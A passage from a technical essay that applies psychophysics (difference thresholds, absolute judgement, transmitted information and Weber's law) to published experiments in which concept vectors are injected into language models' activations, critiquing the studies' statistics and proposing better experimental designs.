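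Taken at face value, the smallest model's answers before training do carry information about strength, but with the sign reversed. Reversing every answer would give an accuracy of 69.8 percent, or a d′ of 0.73. After training, the model's accuracy is 52.2 percent, or a d′ of 0.08. On this reading, training raised the model's accuracy but removed most of the usable signal, which is nearly the opposite of the published conclusion.

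A reversal could arise if the trace of an injection grows with strength up to some point and then shrinks. This is plausible for the pair (10,50), because a vector of length 50 is about 20 times as long as a typical activation at layer 2 of the 8B model. If the trace is largest at a length of about 8, the model would pick the stronger injection in (1,5) and the weaker one in (10,50). Averaging over the pairs would hide both effects. For example, two pairs at 60 percent and one at 10 percent average 43 percent, close to the scores of the untrained 3B and 8B models.

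The scoring method could also explain a below-chance score. If every reply except the right number counts as wrong, a model that gives some third answer on 40 percent of trials and guesses between the two allowed answers on the rest will score about 30 percent. Fornasiere and colleagues dealt with Olmo3.1-32B's "neither" answers by comparing only the logits for the two allowed labels. They needed this comparison to find the strength at which the model stopped guessing.

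Some of the fine-tuning results suggest the same thing. Three trained versions of the 8B model scored exactly 10.0 percent on both tasks, which is the chance level for ten options. The comparison task involves only two sentences, so the scores on it probably reflect answers that named neither sentence, or a fault in the scoring. The smallest model's gain could then come partly from learning to reply with a valid number.

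The original experiment doesn't have this weakness, since it used only the logits for "1" and "2". But its 47 percent for late injections may be below chance, although the paper describes it as chance. If all 9,600 answers behind that figure were independent, the standard error would be about half a point, and 47 percent would be six standard errors below 50. If only the 300 combinations of concept and sentence pair are independent, the standard error is closer to three points, and the shortfall could easily be noise.

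Scores for each layer and pair would show whether reversals occur. Ability could then be measured by using half of the concepts to find out whether the model tends to choose the stronger or the weaker injection at a given setting, and scoring the other half accordingly. This is fairer than measuring each score's distance from 50 percent, which would count scores that fall below 50 percent by chance as ability.

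### A grid that would give thresholds

To measure difference thresholds, an experimenter has to vary the difference while holding the pedestal fixed, then repeat this at other pedestals. A first grid for Llama 3.1 8B at one early layer could look like this, with each cell showing the length of the stronger vector.

| Pedestal | +0 | +0.5 | +1 | +2 | +4 | +8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
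| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | 4 | 4.5 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 12 |

In the first row, only one sentence has an injection, so the row gives an absolute threshold by forced choice. Each other row gives a difference threshold at its pedestal, for instance the difference at which accuracy reaches 75 percent. The differences double at each step because nobody knows even roughly where the thresholds lie. The table includes the last column because a difference of 4 wasn't quite enough to reach 75 percent accuracy at a pedestal of 2.

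That column may be unusable. If accuracy falls again before reaching 75 percent, the model has no threshold at that level for that pedestal, and reporting this is more honest than extending a fitted curve past the data.

The +0 column has no right answer because both sentences have equally strong injections. It shows how the model's preference between positions changes under those injections. *Detecting the Disturbance* measured that preference with no injection, and two strong injections might well change it.

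With 50 concepts, 20 pairs of sentences and both orders, each cell takes 2,000 runs and the whole grid takes 48,000. That is only a third more than the original experiment, which spread its runs over 15 layers. The experimenter would have to choose the layer beforehand, using concepts that don't appear in the grid.

Sentence length and the choice of concept affect what the thresholds mean. The two sentences should have the same number of tokens, as in the study by Fornasiere and colleagues, because every token receives the vector and a longer sentence gets more of it in total. They should also receive the same concept. Zou and colleagues used vectors of equal length to compare concepts that models locate well with concepts they locate badly. The attention heads that affect whether a model reports an injection responded much more strongly to the first group, mainly because those vectors aligned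 better with what the heads respond to. A short vector for one concept could therefore produce a stronger response in these heads than a long vector for another.

The grid should also include an external classifier, such as a version of Rubin and colleagues' classifier trained to identify the stronger of two injections. If the classifier can detect a difference of 0.5 where the model needs 4, that would show the information reaches the point where the model answers, but the model uses it poorly. If both need a difference of 4, the network has probably either lost the finer detail before that point or stored it in a form that a simple classifier can't read.

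Cells at 50 percent also need careful interpretation, because failing to beat chance doesn't prove that a model lacks the ability. When the models Ferrara tested failed to beat chance at reporting changes to their activations, he pooled 11,216 pairs of altered and unaltered runs to show that any advantage over guessing was smaller than 0.15 percentage points. He also ran the same test on a model trained for the task. It scored a d′ of 5.15 on directions it hadn't seen in training, so the test could detect the ability when it was present. A model trained directly on strength comparisons could provide the same check here. The thresholds would be the same whether a model compares strengths as such or just picks the sentence that stands out more.

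## Naming or rating the strength of an injection

A model that can tell which of two sentences has the stronger injection may still be unable to say how strong either injection is. A person can compare two stacks of coins by feeling one after the other, but to call a single stack light, medium or heavy, they also need a standard, such as a memory of how heavy earlier stacks were. Psychologists call this second task absolute judgement. Most questions about an internal state require absolute judgement, because there is usually no second state to compare it with.

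### How many bits a label carries

The share of right answers is a poor measure of absolute judgement. A confusion matrix keeps more of the data. It has a row for each true strength and a column for each answer, and it gives the rate of each answer at each strength. These figures are invented:

| True strength | Answer "low" | Answer "medium" | Answer "high" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 80% | 20% | 0% |
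| Medium | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| High | 0% | 20% | 80% |

The matrix determines how much information the answers transmit about the strengths:

I = Σ p(s, r) · log₂ [p(s, r) / (p(s) · p(r))]

Here p(s, r) is the share of all trials with strength s and answer r, and p(s) and p(r) are the overall shares of that strength and that answer. The ratio is how often a combination occurs relative to how often it would occur if the answers were unrelated to the strengths. The unit is the bit, the information needed to decide between two equally likely options.

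If the three strengths are equally common, the answers in the table transmit 0.78 bits. Perfect answers would transmit log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. So although the answers in the table are right 80 percent of the time, they transmit about half as much information as perfect answers would, and less than the answers of a model that perfectly separates two strengths.

Accuracy can also be a very misleading measure of how much information a model's answers carry about the strength. A model that always answers "medium" is right on a third of trials, but its answers carry no information. A model that always swaps "low" and "high" but gets "medium" right has the same accuracy, yet its answers carry the full 1.58 bits, because anyone who knows about the swap can recover every strength.

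Transmitted information is also an imperfect measure, because chance patterns in a small sample inflate it. With ten strengths and ten possible answers, a model that answers at random would appear to transmit about 0.2 bits over 300 trials.

### The limit in people

Miller (1956), in *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*, collected measurements of this kind for human senses. In one experiment, listeners heard a tone, identified it by number, and then learned the right answer. They never confused two or three tones and rarely confused four, but they made frequent mistakes with five or more. As the number of tones rose to 14, the transmitted information levelled off at about 2.5 bits, which is equivalent to labelling about six tones without error.

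Loudness gave 2.3 bits, saltiness 1.9, and the position of a pointer between two marks 3.25. The average across all the simple attributes Miller reviewed was 2.6 bits, or about 6.5 categories.

This limit doesn't seem to come from how finely people hear. If neighbouring tones had been too close to tell apart, spreading them out should have helped, but changing the range of the tones by a factor of about 20 made little difference to the information transmitted. Listeners who could identify five high tones in one session and five low tones in another also couldn't identify all ten together. The number of labels a person can use is therefore a poor guide to their difference threshold.

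People judging a pointer's position did about as well when they could give any number from 0 to 100 as when they could name only the positions in use. They transmitted more information when size, brightness and colour all changed together (4.1 bits) than when only one of these changed (2.7 bits on average). A stronger injection also changes many things at once, such as how likely the model is to mention the concept and how well it can do arithmetic. A model could label strengths well by using several of these side effects, even if it had no single internal measure of strength.

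There is no reason to expect the same limit in a transformer. A person has to remember the standards, while a transformer can attend to earlier examples for as long as they remain in the conversation. If those examples have labels, the task is closer to comparing the new injection with several known ones.

### Four labels and no examples

The first version of *Detecting the Disturbance* included a test without such standards. The prompt defined injection strengths of 1 to 5 as weak, 5 to 10 as moderate, 10 to 15 as strong and 15 or above as very strong. The experimenters then injected a concept vector into Llama 3.1 8B and asked it for the category.

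In the best configuration, an injection of length 9 at layer 18, the model chose the right label 70 percent of the time. Across all configurations it was right 18.3 percent of the time, below the 25 percent expected from guessing among four labels.

The 70 percent score is weak evidence of any ability. With ten concepts, it probably means seven right answers out of ten, and it is the highest of dozens of scores. More importantly, each configuration used a single strength, so the right label was the same for every concept. At length 9 that label was "moderate", so a model that habitually answered "moderate" would score very well there whatever it detected.

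The overall score fits such a habit too. The experimenters used only the lengths 4, 9 and 16, so "strong" was never the right answer, and "moderate" was right on a third of trials. An answer counted only if a second model also judged it coherent. If Llama had answered "moderate" every time and 55 percent of its replies had passed that check, it would have scored 18.3 percent. This is only one possibility, and the paper didn't include a confusion matrix, which would have settled the matter. The 25 percent baseline is also wrong, since a model that guessed would lose some of its correct guesses to the coherence check.

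The task may have been impossible because the numbers in the prompt are lengths of an added vector, and nothing in the prompt or in ordinary text connects a length of 10 to anything the model could detect. An example reply in the paper repeats the definition of its label. The experimenters also injected only at layers 9, 12, 15 and 18, and in the later version of the paper, the model's comparisons of two sentences fell to chance beyond layer 10. That version omits the four-label results but keeps the prompt in an appendix.

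### Three labels learned from examples

The SPAR study, which set its strengths relative to a ceiling based on arithmetic, supplied the missing standards. In each conversation, the user repeats a phrase such as "On the low-medium-high scale, this is", and the software injects a concept vector at every token of that message. In the examples, the reply already contains the right label. After several examples, the model has to fill in the last reply itself, for a concept that didn't appear in them. Because the user's message is the same every time, its wording gives no clue to the label.

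The researchers tested five open models with ten wordings of the prompt. Performance rose with the number of examples. Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3-32B became nearly perfect, Qwen3-8B was less accurate and more erratic, and the two Olmo models scored lowest. Olmo3.1-32B is about as large as the two best models, so size alone doesn't explain the ranking.

This is much better evidence than the four-label test, because the right label varies and always giving the same answer would be right only a third of the time. A nearly perfect score on three equally common labels means the answers carry close to 1.58 bits.

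The scores of the weaker models are harder to interpret. The study scored each model by the probability it gave the right label, so any probability on other words lowered its score. In a companion task about which layer had received the injection, most models started below chance because they favoured words like "Please" and "Sure". If the same happened in the strength task, part of the improvement came from learning to reply with one of the three labels. Dividing each label's probability by the total for all three would remove that part.

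The researchers also chose the base strength for each model that gave the best score on this task. The base strength ranged from 0.25 times the ceiling in Olmo3.1-32B to the full ceiling in Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B. The scores therefore show what each model can do at its most favourable strengths.

### Strengths that were not in the examples

In a second test, the researchers kept the three strengths in the examples but tested the models on a range of other strengths. Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3-32B mostly answered "low" for the weakest injections, then "medium", then "high" as the strength increased. The other three models didn't show this pattern.

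This shows that the two best models' ability is not limited to the three exact strengths in the examples. Something in the network must change in an orderly way with injection strength across different concepts, and the model must be able to use it. The researchers conclude that the models pick up a continuous signal of how strongly a concept is present.

The signal could still be fairly coarse. A model would produce the same sequence of answers if it gave each new injection the label of the most similar example, which requires only enough resolution to tell which of the three examples is nearest. A model with very fine resolution would also give these answers, because the task allows only three labels.

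A near-perfect score at labeling the three strengths puts an upper limit on the model's difference threshold but almost no lower limit. Suppose the strengths are a distance d apart, the model registers each one with normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ, and it switches labels halfway between them. If σ were 0.25d, the model would label 97 percent of trials correctly, and its difference threshold at 75 percent correct in a two-sentence comparison with the same noise would be about 0.24d. If σ were 0.025d, the threshold would be ten times smaller, but labeling accuracy could rise by only three points.

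The test on new strengths could give a better estimate, because it measures how sharply the answers change at the boundary between two labels. Under the same assumptions, the share of "high" answers rises from 25 to 75 percent over a range 1.35σ wide, and the difference threshold is about 0.95σ. If that range ran from 0.40 to 0.50 times the ceiling, the threshold would be about 0.07 times the ceiling. This would probably be an overestimate, since the boundary may shift with the concept, the wording and the choice of examples, and averaging over those shifts makes the curve shallower.

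The other option is to keep adding labels until the transmitted information stops rising, as in the experiments Miller reviewed. Ten equally likely strengths allow up to 3.32 bits, so if a model levelled off at 2.5 bits, the limit would come from the model rather than the number of labels. None of the injection studies described here has used this method.

### Labels for natural activation levels

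Injections are artificial, so a model that labels them well might still be unable to label the activations that ordinary text produces. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) tested these with a method borrowed from neurofeedback, in which people see a live score of their own brain activity and try to change it.

The researchers ran short first-person descriptions of moral and immoral behaviour through a model. For each sentence, they averaged the residual stream over all tokens at one layer and measured how far the average lay along a chosen direction. They labelled sentences above the median 1 and the rest 0. The model then saw up to 256 labelled sentences and had to label a new one. The prompt described the label as a score of "the activation of your brain when speaking each sentence".

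Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy rose with the number of examples and depended on the direction. It was highest for the direction that best separated moral from immoral sentences. Among directions with no obvious meaning, the model did better on those along which the activations varied more. In every case it did much worse than a simple classifier with direct access to the activations, so missing information in the network can't explain most of the shortfall.

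Two labels can carry at most one bit, but even their accuracy says something about resolution. If the natural levels follow a bell curve and the model registers each one with noise σ, measured in standard deviations of that curve, then:

accuracy = ½ + (1/π) · arcsin(1/√(1 + σ²))

At 75 percent accuracy, σ would be 1, meaning the noise is as large as the natural variation between sentences. Two sentences would then have to differ by about one standard deviation for the model to order them correctly three times in four. At 90 percent accuracy, σ would be about 0.32. The researchers also tried eight levels instead of two, but the eight-level results they show are for a different task, in which the model had to produce activations that matched a label.

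This calculation assumes that the model reads its own activations, but the experiment doesn't require it to. Different sentences produce different activations, so a model could learn that sentences about cheating get a 0 and apply that rule using only the text. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) makes a similar criticism of the part of the study in which models had to control their activations. It argues that the design doesn't guarantee that the model has access to anything an outside observer lacks.

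One way around the problem is to combine the two methods. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) used a similar labelling task about which of two beliefs was dominant in the model. It then injected a state representing the opposite belief without changing the text, and the model's reports changed accordingly. Repeating this with graded injection strengths would test whether labels learned from natural activations also apply to injected ones.

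### Ratings from 0 to 9

Researchers often ask a model to rate its own state with a number, without giving it any labelled examples. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, examined such ratings in eight Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. They used 800 conversations, 60 percent about everyday tasks and interests and the rest about situations chosen to bring out particular states. During the conversations, they asked each model to rate from 0 to 9 how happy, interested, focused or impulsive it was. For each rating, they recorded the average of the ten digits, weighted by the probability the model gave to each.

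For comparison, they built a probe for each state. Each probe is a direction that distinguishes between two kinds of activations, such as those from replies in a happy tone and those from replies in a sad tone. An activation's probe score is its position along that direction.

Injecting the probe's direction into the residual stream with a negative and then a positive sign changed the rating as expected in 25 of the 32 combinations of model and state. The average change was 2.1 points for happiness and between 0.9 and 1.0 for the other three states. The ratings therefore depend on activations, not just on the text of the conversation.

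But reversing the sign of an injection typically moved the rating by only one or two digits, even though the injections were strong enough to change the tone of the replies. The changes also varied widely around the average. The happiness rating moved by 5.3 points in the smallest Llama model and by almost nothing in Gemma 3 4B, while the impulsivity rating in Gemma 3 1B moved by 4.6 points in the wrong direction.

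The models also used little of the scale when there was no injection. When the software always picked the most probable digit, the ratings had an entropy of 0.53 to 1.06 bits, depending on the state, compared with 3.32 bits for ten equally common digits. Entropy measures how varied the ratings are, and it is the most information they could carry. The narrow range may be partly because the states themselves varied little, so it doesn't show how many levels the models could report under injections of different strengths. The weighted averages kept more information, and for three of the four states they tracked the probe scores more closely than the single digits did.

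### Which state the number describes

A rating can rise and fall with an injection without measuring the injected state. In two of the Llama models, Martorell and Bianchi also injected 20 random directions for each probe, matched to the length of the probe's direction. The probe's direction changed the rating more than any of the 20 random ones in only four of eight cases. In the smallest model, between 11 and 20 of the random directions changed the ratings of interest, focus and impulsivity more than the matching probe did.

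The association between ratings and probe scores was no more specific without any injection. A rating was more closely related to the probe for its own state than to any of the other three in only 9 of the 32 combinations, compared with about 8 expected by chance. In Llama 3.1 8B, the happiness rating was far more closely related to the probe for interest than to the probe for happiness. Ratings of the model's own state were almost as closely related to its ratings of the user as to its ratings of "the assistant".

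*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) found a more extreme mismatch when it asked models to name an injected emotion while the injection was still active. In four setups with Qwen models, at most 3.9 percent of reports named pain when pain was the injected state. For the 7-billion-parameter model, 69 percent of the reports read as sadness instead. A pain scale from 0 to 9 would be of little use for measuring that injection, even if the model used many different digits.

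The question can also change the state it asks about. Martorell and Bianchi compared the probe score at the start of the model's answer to the rating question with the score at the start of its reply to the user's real next message. The median difference was 3.1 standard deviations. Asking how long the previous response had been shifted the scores by the same amount, so the shift isn't specific to questions about feelings. The rating question also typically reduced the spread of probe scores across conversations to about a fifth of its original size, so most of the difference between happier and sadder conversations along that direction was gone by the time the model gave its number.

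In an experiment on Llama 3.2 3B, researchers injected each direction into different parts of the conversation and measured how many points the rating moved between the negative and the positive injection.

| State | Whole conversation | Only before the question | From the question onwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 0.46 | −0.01 | 0.47 |
| Interest | 0.65 | 0.02 | 0.64 |
| Focus | 2.75 | 0.81 | 1.86 |
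| Impulsivity | 1.54 | 0.04 | 1.36 |

Except for focus, injections that ended before the question barely changed the rating, even though they shifted the probe scores of the preceding response by 9 to 16 standard deviations. If there is an absolute threshold for reporting an earlier state in this way, it must be very high.

In the SPAR study, the injection also ended before the model answered, yet the two best models labelled its strength almost perfectly. They were about ten times as large as Llama 3.2 3B, and the injection covered the question instead of an earlier message. They also had labelled examples, which could have taught them which tokens mattered and what "high" meant. Running the SPAR task on Llama 3.2 3B, with the injection placed one message earlier in half of the conversations, would help separate these explanations.

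## Whether the threshold grows in proportion to strength

Suppose a model can just tell an injection of strength 2 from one of strength 2.5. At strength 8, it might still need a difference of only 0.5, or it might need a difference of 2. Weber's law predicts a difference of 2, because the threshold would stay at a quarter of the pedestal strength (a Weber fraction of 0.25). Testing this requires measuring the threshold at more than one pedestal.

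### The laws as slopes

Most of the candidate laws have the same form, where T is the difference threshold and P is the pedestal:

T = k · Pᵐ, or log T = log k + m · log P

On a plot of log T against log P, this is a straight line with slope m. The table shows three slopes for an observer with a threshold of 0.5 at a pedestal of 1.

| Slope | P = 1 | P = 2 | P = 4 | P = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (constant threshold) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
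| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 1 | 1.41 |
| 1 (Weber's law) | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

Human senses follow Weber's law only approximately. *Weber's Law as the emergent phenomenon of choices based on global inhibition* (Penconek, 2025) reports that the law broadly holds for vision, hearing, pressure, smell and taste, but many experiments have found violations, which are especially large for dim light. A common correction adds a constant P₀ to the pedestal P, so that the threshold is T = k(P + P₀). The log-log slope is then close to 0 when the pedestal is much smaller than P₀ and close to 1 when it is much larger.

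Near the absolute threshold, the difference threshold can fall as the pedestal rises. Suppose an observer's internal response is the square of the strength, and the observer can tell two strengths apart only if the responses differ by at least 1. The strength must then increase by 1 from a pedestal of 0, but by only about 0.41 from a pedestal of 1, because the response curve is steeper there. If the response flattens at higher strengths, the threshold rises again, so a plot of threshold against pedestal has a dip.

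According to *Homeostasis at different backgrounds*, Gustav Fechner gave Weber's law its name. He treated every just noticeable difference as an equal step in sensation (how strong a stimulus seems), which makes sensation grow with the logarithm of the stimulus. S. S. Stevens proposed that sensation grows as a power of the stimulus, with a different exponent for each sense. Neither scale determines the thresholds by itself, since a threshold also depends on how noisy the response is.

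### A linear response with fixed noise

The matched filter, the best possible reader of the raw activations, gives a constant threshold. In units of noise, its reading of a sentence with an injection of strength α averages αD, where D is the d′ for an injection of strength 1. The noise is the same at every strength. If one sentence has strength P and the other has strength P + T, the two readings differ on average by:

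(P + T)D − PD = TD

The pedestal cancels out, and the reader is right 75 percent of the time when TD is 0.95, so the threshold T is 0.95/D. If D is 2, the threshold is 0.48 whether the pedestal is 2 or 20. The slope of threshold against pedestal is 0, and the Weber fraction, which is the threshold divided by the pedestal, falls from 0.24 at a pedestal of 2 to 0.024 at a pedestal of 20.

Whether the threshold grows in proportion to strength depends on the kind of noise. In a language model, the noise comes from differences between prompts, sentences and concepts. If each sentence adds its own amount to the reading, as a sentence about food might do for "bread", the noise stays the same size at every strength. But sentences may also differ in how strongly they transmit the injection. If one sentence transmits 80 percent of the injected strength and another 120 percent, the error grows with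 the strength.

If only this second kind of noise is present, the two readings are g₁α₁ and g₂α₂, where g₁ and g₂ are the shares transmitted. Which reading is larger depends only on the ratio of the strengths and the ratio of the shares, so Weber's law holds exactly. If the shares typically vary by about 20 percent, the Weber fraction is about 0.21. When both kinds of noise are present, the fixed kind matters most for weak injections and the proportional kind for strong ones, so the slope rises from 0 to 1 as strength increases. A slope of 1 would be poor evidence that the network represents strength on a logarithmic scale, because a linear response can also produce it.

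### What normalisation would do

The matched filter reads the raw residual stream, but a transformer's attention components and MLPs read a normalised copy. A simple model, which appears in none of the published studies, shows what normalisation alone would do to the threshold. It makes five assumptions:

- The stream has the same length r at every token before the injection.
- The injected vector is at right angles to the stream.
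- Normalisation divides the stream by its total length and does nothing else.
- The reader uses one layer's copy, and only the part of it that lies along the injected direction.
- The noise has a fixed size σ after normalisation.

By Pythagoras, an injection of length α makes the stream √(r² + α²) long. The part along the injected direction is then:

φ(α) = α / √(r² + α²)

This response rises almost linearly at first and levels off at 1. Its slope is r²/(r² + α²)^1.5. Since the difference threshold is roughly the noise divided by the slope of the response, at a pedestal of α it is:

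T = σ · (r² + α²)^1.5 / r²

Taking logarithms and differentiating gives the slope of log T against log α:

m = 3α² / (r² + α²)

The last column of the table uses an invented reader whose threshold for weak injections is 2 percent of the stream's length.

| Pedestal as a multiple of r | Threshold compared with the weakest injections | Slope | Weber fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.02 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
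| 0.25 | 1.10 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 1.40 | 0.60 | 0.056 |
| 0.71 | 1.84 | 1.00 | 0.052 |
| 1 | 2.83 | 1.50 | 0.057 |
| 2 | 11.2 | 2.40 | 0.11 |

The threshold is nearly constant for weak injections. The slope passes through Weber's value of 1 at 0.71 times the length of the stream and then keeps rising towards 3. An experimenter who tested only pedestals between half and the full length of the stream would find Weber fractions between 0.052 and 0.057 and probably report that the model obeys Weber's law. Testing pedestals below a quarter of the stream's length would reveal the mistake, because the Weber fraction is much larger there.

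The formula works only when the threshold is small compared with the pedestal and the stream. A coarser reader may have no threshold for strong injections. For example, a reader that needs two responses to differ by 0.1 can't distinguish a pedestal of 2.1r from any stronger injection, because the response at 2.1r is already above 0.9 and can't exceed 1.

The exact numbers also depend on the assumptions. A strong injection shrinks the part of the normalised copy that lies along the original stream, and a reader that also used this part would in effect be measuring an angle. Its threshold would grow as r² + α², so the slope would reach 1 at α = r and never exceed 2. The model may also compare strengths at a later layer than the injection. If the stream there is twice as long and the injection is intact, the bend in the plot moves to twice the strength. In either case, normalisation should still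 make the threshold flat for weak injections and make it grow faster than Weber's law predicts for very strong ones.

### Testing the laws on published scores

In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Llama 3.1 8B scored 73 percent on the pair (2,6) and 83 percent on (3,7) with injections at layer 3, whereas Weber's law predicts a higher score on (2,6).

Given the 83 percent score for (3,7), each law predicts a score for (2,6). The normalisation prediction uses a stream length of 2.46, which Rubin and colleagues measured at layer 2 of the same model. Weber's law here means a logarithmic response with fixed noise.

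| | Score for (2,6) |
|---|---|
| Constant threshold | 83% |
| Weber's law | 89% |
| Normalised stream | 95% |
| Observed | 73% |

The observed score is on the wrong side of all three predictions. These scores imply rough thresholds of 4.4 at a pedestal of 2 and 2.8 at a pedestal of 3, which give a slope of about −1.1.

A response that accelerates with strength could explain the order. If it grew with the cube of the strength, d′ for (3,7) would be about 1.5 times that for (2,6), which matches the data. But (4,8) would then be even easier, at about 91 percent, and accuracy did not exceed 83 percent for any pair at any layer. The response would have to accelerate and then flatten, as it does around a dip, which is possible if some of the ten concepts barely registered at strength 2.

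The data can't establish a dip, though. The 300 combinations of concept and sentence pair all come from the same ten concepts, so they aren't independent. If they were, the ten-point gap would be about three standard errors. But the gap would appear if accuracy on just two concepts rose from chance on (2,6) to perfect on (3,7). The choice of layer 3 also favours (3,7), because that pair scored best there.

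The pedestals are also too close together. Even with each threshold known to within 10 percent, pedestals of 2 and 3 would give the slope a standard error of about 0.35, compared with 0.05 for pedestals of 1 and 16. Results from one layer of one small model would also be weak evidence about others, especially as the stream's length, which sets the bend under normalisation, differs between layers and models.

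*Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* used the pairs (1,5), (2,10) and (10,50), which are better suited to the question. Each has a ratio of five, so Weber's law predicts the same accuracy for all three. A linear response with fixed noise predicts that accuracy rises from the first pair to the third, because the differences are 4, 8 and 40. If the stream is normalised, accuracy should fall, because with a stream length of 2.46 the two responses differ by 0.52 in the first pair, 0.34 in the second and 0.03 in the third. The study averages over the three pairs, but scoring each pair separately would test these predictions without new runs, provided that the model's answers aren't reversed at some strengths.

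Nobody appears to have published a Weber fraction for injected strength.

### Weber fractions for written numbers

The closest measurement on language models concerns quantities in text. Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, studied three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. In the first part of the study, Cacioli put 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000 into simple sentences, averaged each model's activations for each number over five sentences, and measured the distances between the averages. The averages for 10 and 20 should be as far apart as those for 90 and 100 if the scale is linear, and as far apart as those for 50 and 100 if it is logarithmic.

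The logarithmic scale fitted better than the linear one at every layer Cacioli analysed, which was roughly the second half of each network. At Llama's best layers, the logarithmic scale accounted for 83 to 88 percent of the variation in distance, compared with 14 to 32 percent for the linear scale. Llama's and Mistral's representations of durations and distances were also compressed, although a power law sometimes fitted the durations better than a logarithm.

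The second part tested the models' answers. Cacioli asked them which of two quantities was larger, and wrote the quantities in different formats, such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight", so that the models couldn't just compare digits. The larger quantity was between 1.05 and 3 times the smaller.

| Model | Accuracy | Better predictor of accuracy | Weber fraction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
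| Llama-3-8B | 78.5% | Ratio | 0.20 | 0.04 to 0.36 |
| Mistral-7B | 74.8% | Difference | 0.53 | not given |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 83.9% | Ratio | 0.18 | 0.04 to 1.53 |

Human Weber fractions for numbers lie between about 0.10 and 0.25, and the estimates for Llama and Qwen seem similar to human ones. But the intervals are so wide that either model could be much better or worse than people. Mistral's figure is hard to interpret as a Weber fraction because the model's accuracy depended more on the difference between the quantities than on their ratio.

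The threshold of 0.20 also fits Llama's raw scores poorly. The model was right 75.2 percent of the time when the quantities differed by 5 percent, so its threshold at 75 percent correct would be about 0.05. The higher figure must depend on how Cacioli fitted the curve and corrected for the model's preference for one answer position. When one quantity was three times the other, the model got 10.8 percent of the questions wrong, whereas an observer with a threshold of 0.20 and no lapses would almost never make a mistake. Most of those errors probably have another cause, such as misreading one of the expressions.

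Models with logarithmic activations also couldn't always compare magnitudes. Llama and Mistral performed at chance on durations and distances, although this may be because the questions mixed units, such as 200 days and a year. Mistral scored 50 percent even on numbers written in digits, because it chose answers by their position.

Cacioli then added a vector to the activations, much like an injection, along the direction that best predicted the logarithm of the number. At layer 5 of Llama, this moved the probability of the model's answer by 2.8 percentage points on average, about four times as much as random directions did. At layer 23, where the logarithmic spacing was clearest, it had only about 1.2 times the effect of random directions. Adding a single vector might not reveal a more complicated use of the late layers. Still, a researcher who found a logarithmic code for injected strength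 at some layer would need to show that the model's answers depend on that layer.

### Efficient coding

Wu and colleagues' argument for a logarithmic code, that a model should best distinguish the numbers it meets most often, resembles a theory from neuroscience called efficient coding. In a simple version of the theory, the slope of the response at each value n is proportional to p(n), the frequency of that value. The threshold is the noise divided by the slope, so:

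T ∝ 1 / p(n)

If frequency falls as 1/n, the threshold grows in proportion to n, which is Weber's law. Adding up the slopes gives a response that grows with log n.

To see whether text meets the condition, Cacioli counted about 6 million whole numbers in 500,000 web documents. Their frequency fell as 1/n^0.77, which Cacioli considers close enough to 1/n for the theory to predict a roughly logarithmic response. Taken literally, the simple formula gives a slope of 0.77 for the threshold and a response that grows as n^0.23. The activations were far more compressed, with an exponent of about 0.01, so the frequencies are consistent with the kind of compression but not the amount. Cacioli suggests that the extra compression might arise because models must represent numbers in the same space as everything else they know. The study did not train a model on text with altered number frequencies, so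 the link between frequency and spacing remains a correlation.

Some of the spacing comes from the way people write numbers. In *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, Cacioli (2026) found that activations in six models jump between 9 and 10 and between 99 and 100, where the number of digits changes. A logarithmic scale with an added jump fitted better than a purely logarithmic one at every layer analysed. The paper found no similar jump between temperatures people call cold and those they call hot. An injected vector has no digits, so the effect of digit count can't apply to its strength.

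The frequency argument is also hard to apply here, since ordinary training contains no injections. But text already varies in how strongly it evokes a concept such as bread, so the network might have an efficient code for that natural range and use it for injections too.

But if the natural levels follow a bell curve, efficient coding doesn't predict Weber's law. The threshold should be lowest at the average level, 1.6 times as high one standard deviation away, 7 times as high at two and 90 times as high at three. Many injections probably lie further out, since a vector a tenth as long as the activation can amount to several standard deviations. A network with these thresholds would barely distinguish strong injections from each other, but Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3-32B labelled three injection strengths almost perfectly in the SPAR study. Their ability more likely comes from side effects of the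 injection, or from general machinery for comparing tokens, than from a code adapted to strength.

### Electrical stimulation of the brain

Stimulating the brain with electrodes is a closer parallel to injection because it adds a signal partway along a pathway, skipping the stages that would normally process it first. *Behavioral assessment of sensitivity to intracortical microstimulation of primate somatosensory cortex* (2015) measured absolute and difference thresholds in monkeys with electrodes in the area of the brain that handles touch. Ordinary touch follows Weber's law, but the difference threshold for electrical stimulation stayed nearly constant as the current rose, according to the University of Chicago's *Creating an artificial sense of touch through electrical stimuli*.

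*A computational model that predicts behavioral sensitivity to intracortical microstimulation* (Kim, Callier and Bensmaia, 2016), a later paper by some of the same researchers, offers an explanation. It used data from two macaques that felt two trains of electrical pulses in succession, each lasting up to a second, and looked left or right to show which was stronger. One train had a fixed current of 70 microamps in some experiments and 30 or 100 in others. The researchers simulated how neurons near the electrode would respond and fitted the simulation to the animals' choices. The simulation explained 97 percent of the variance in those choices and 91 percent in a separate set of data, though the researchers refitted its overall sensitivity for each experiment.

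They then compared the simulated responses with recordings of real neurons during pressure on the skin. Two things differed: how the response grew with the stimulus, and how the noise grew with the response. If the response grows as αᵃ and its variance grows as the response to the power b, the slope of log threshold against log pedestal is:

m = 1 − a + ab/2

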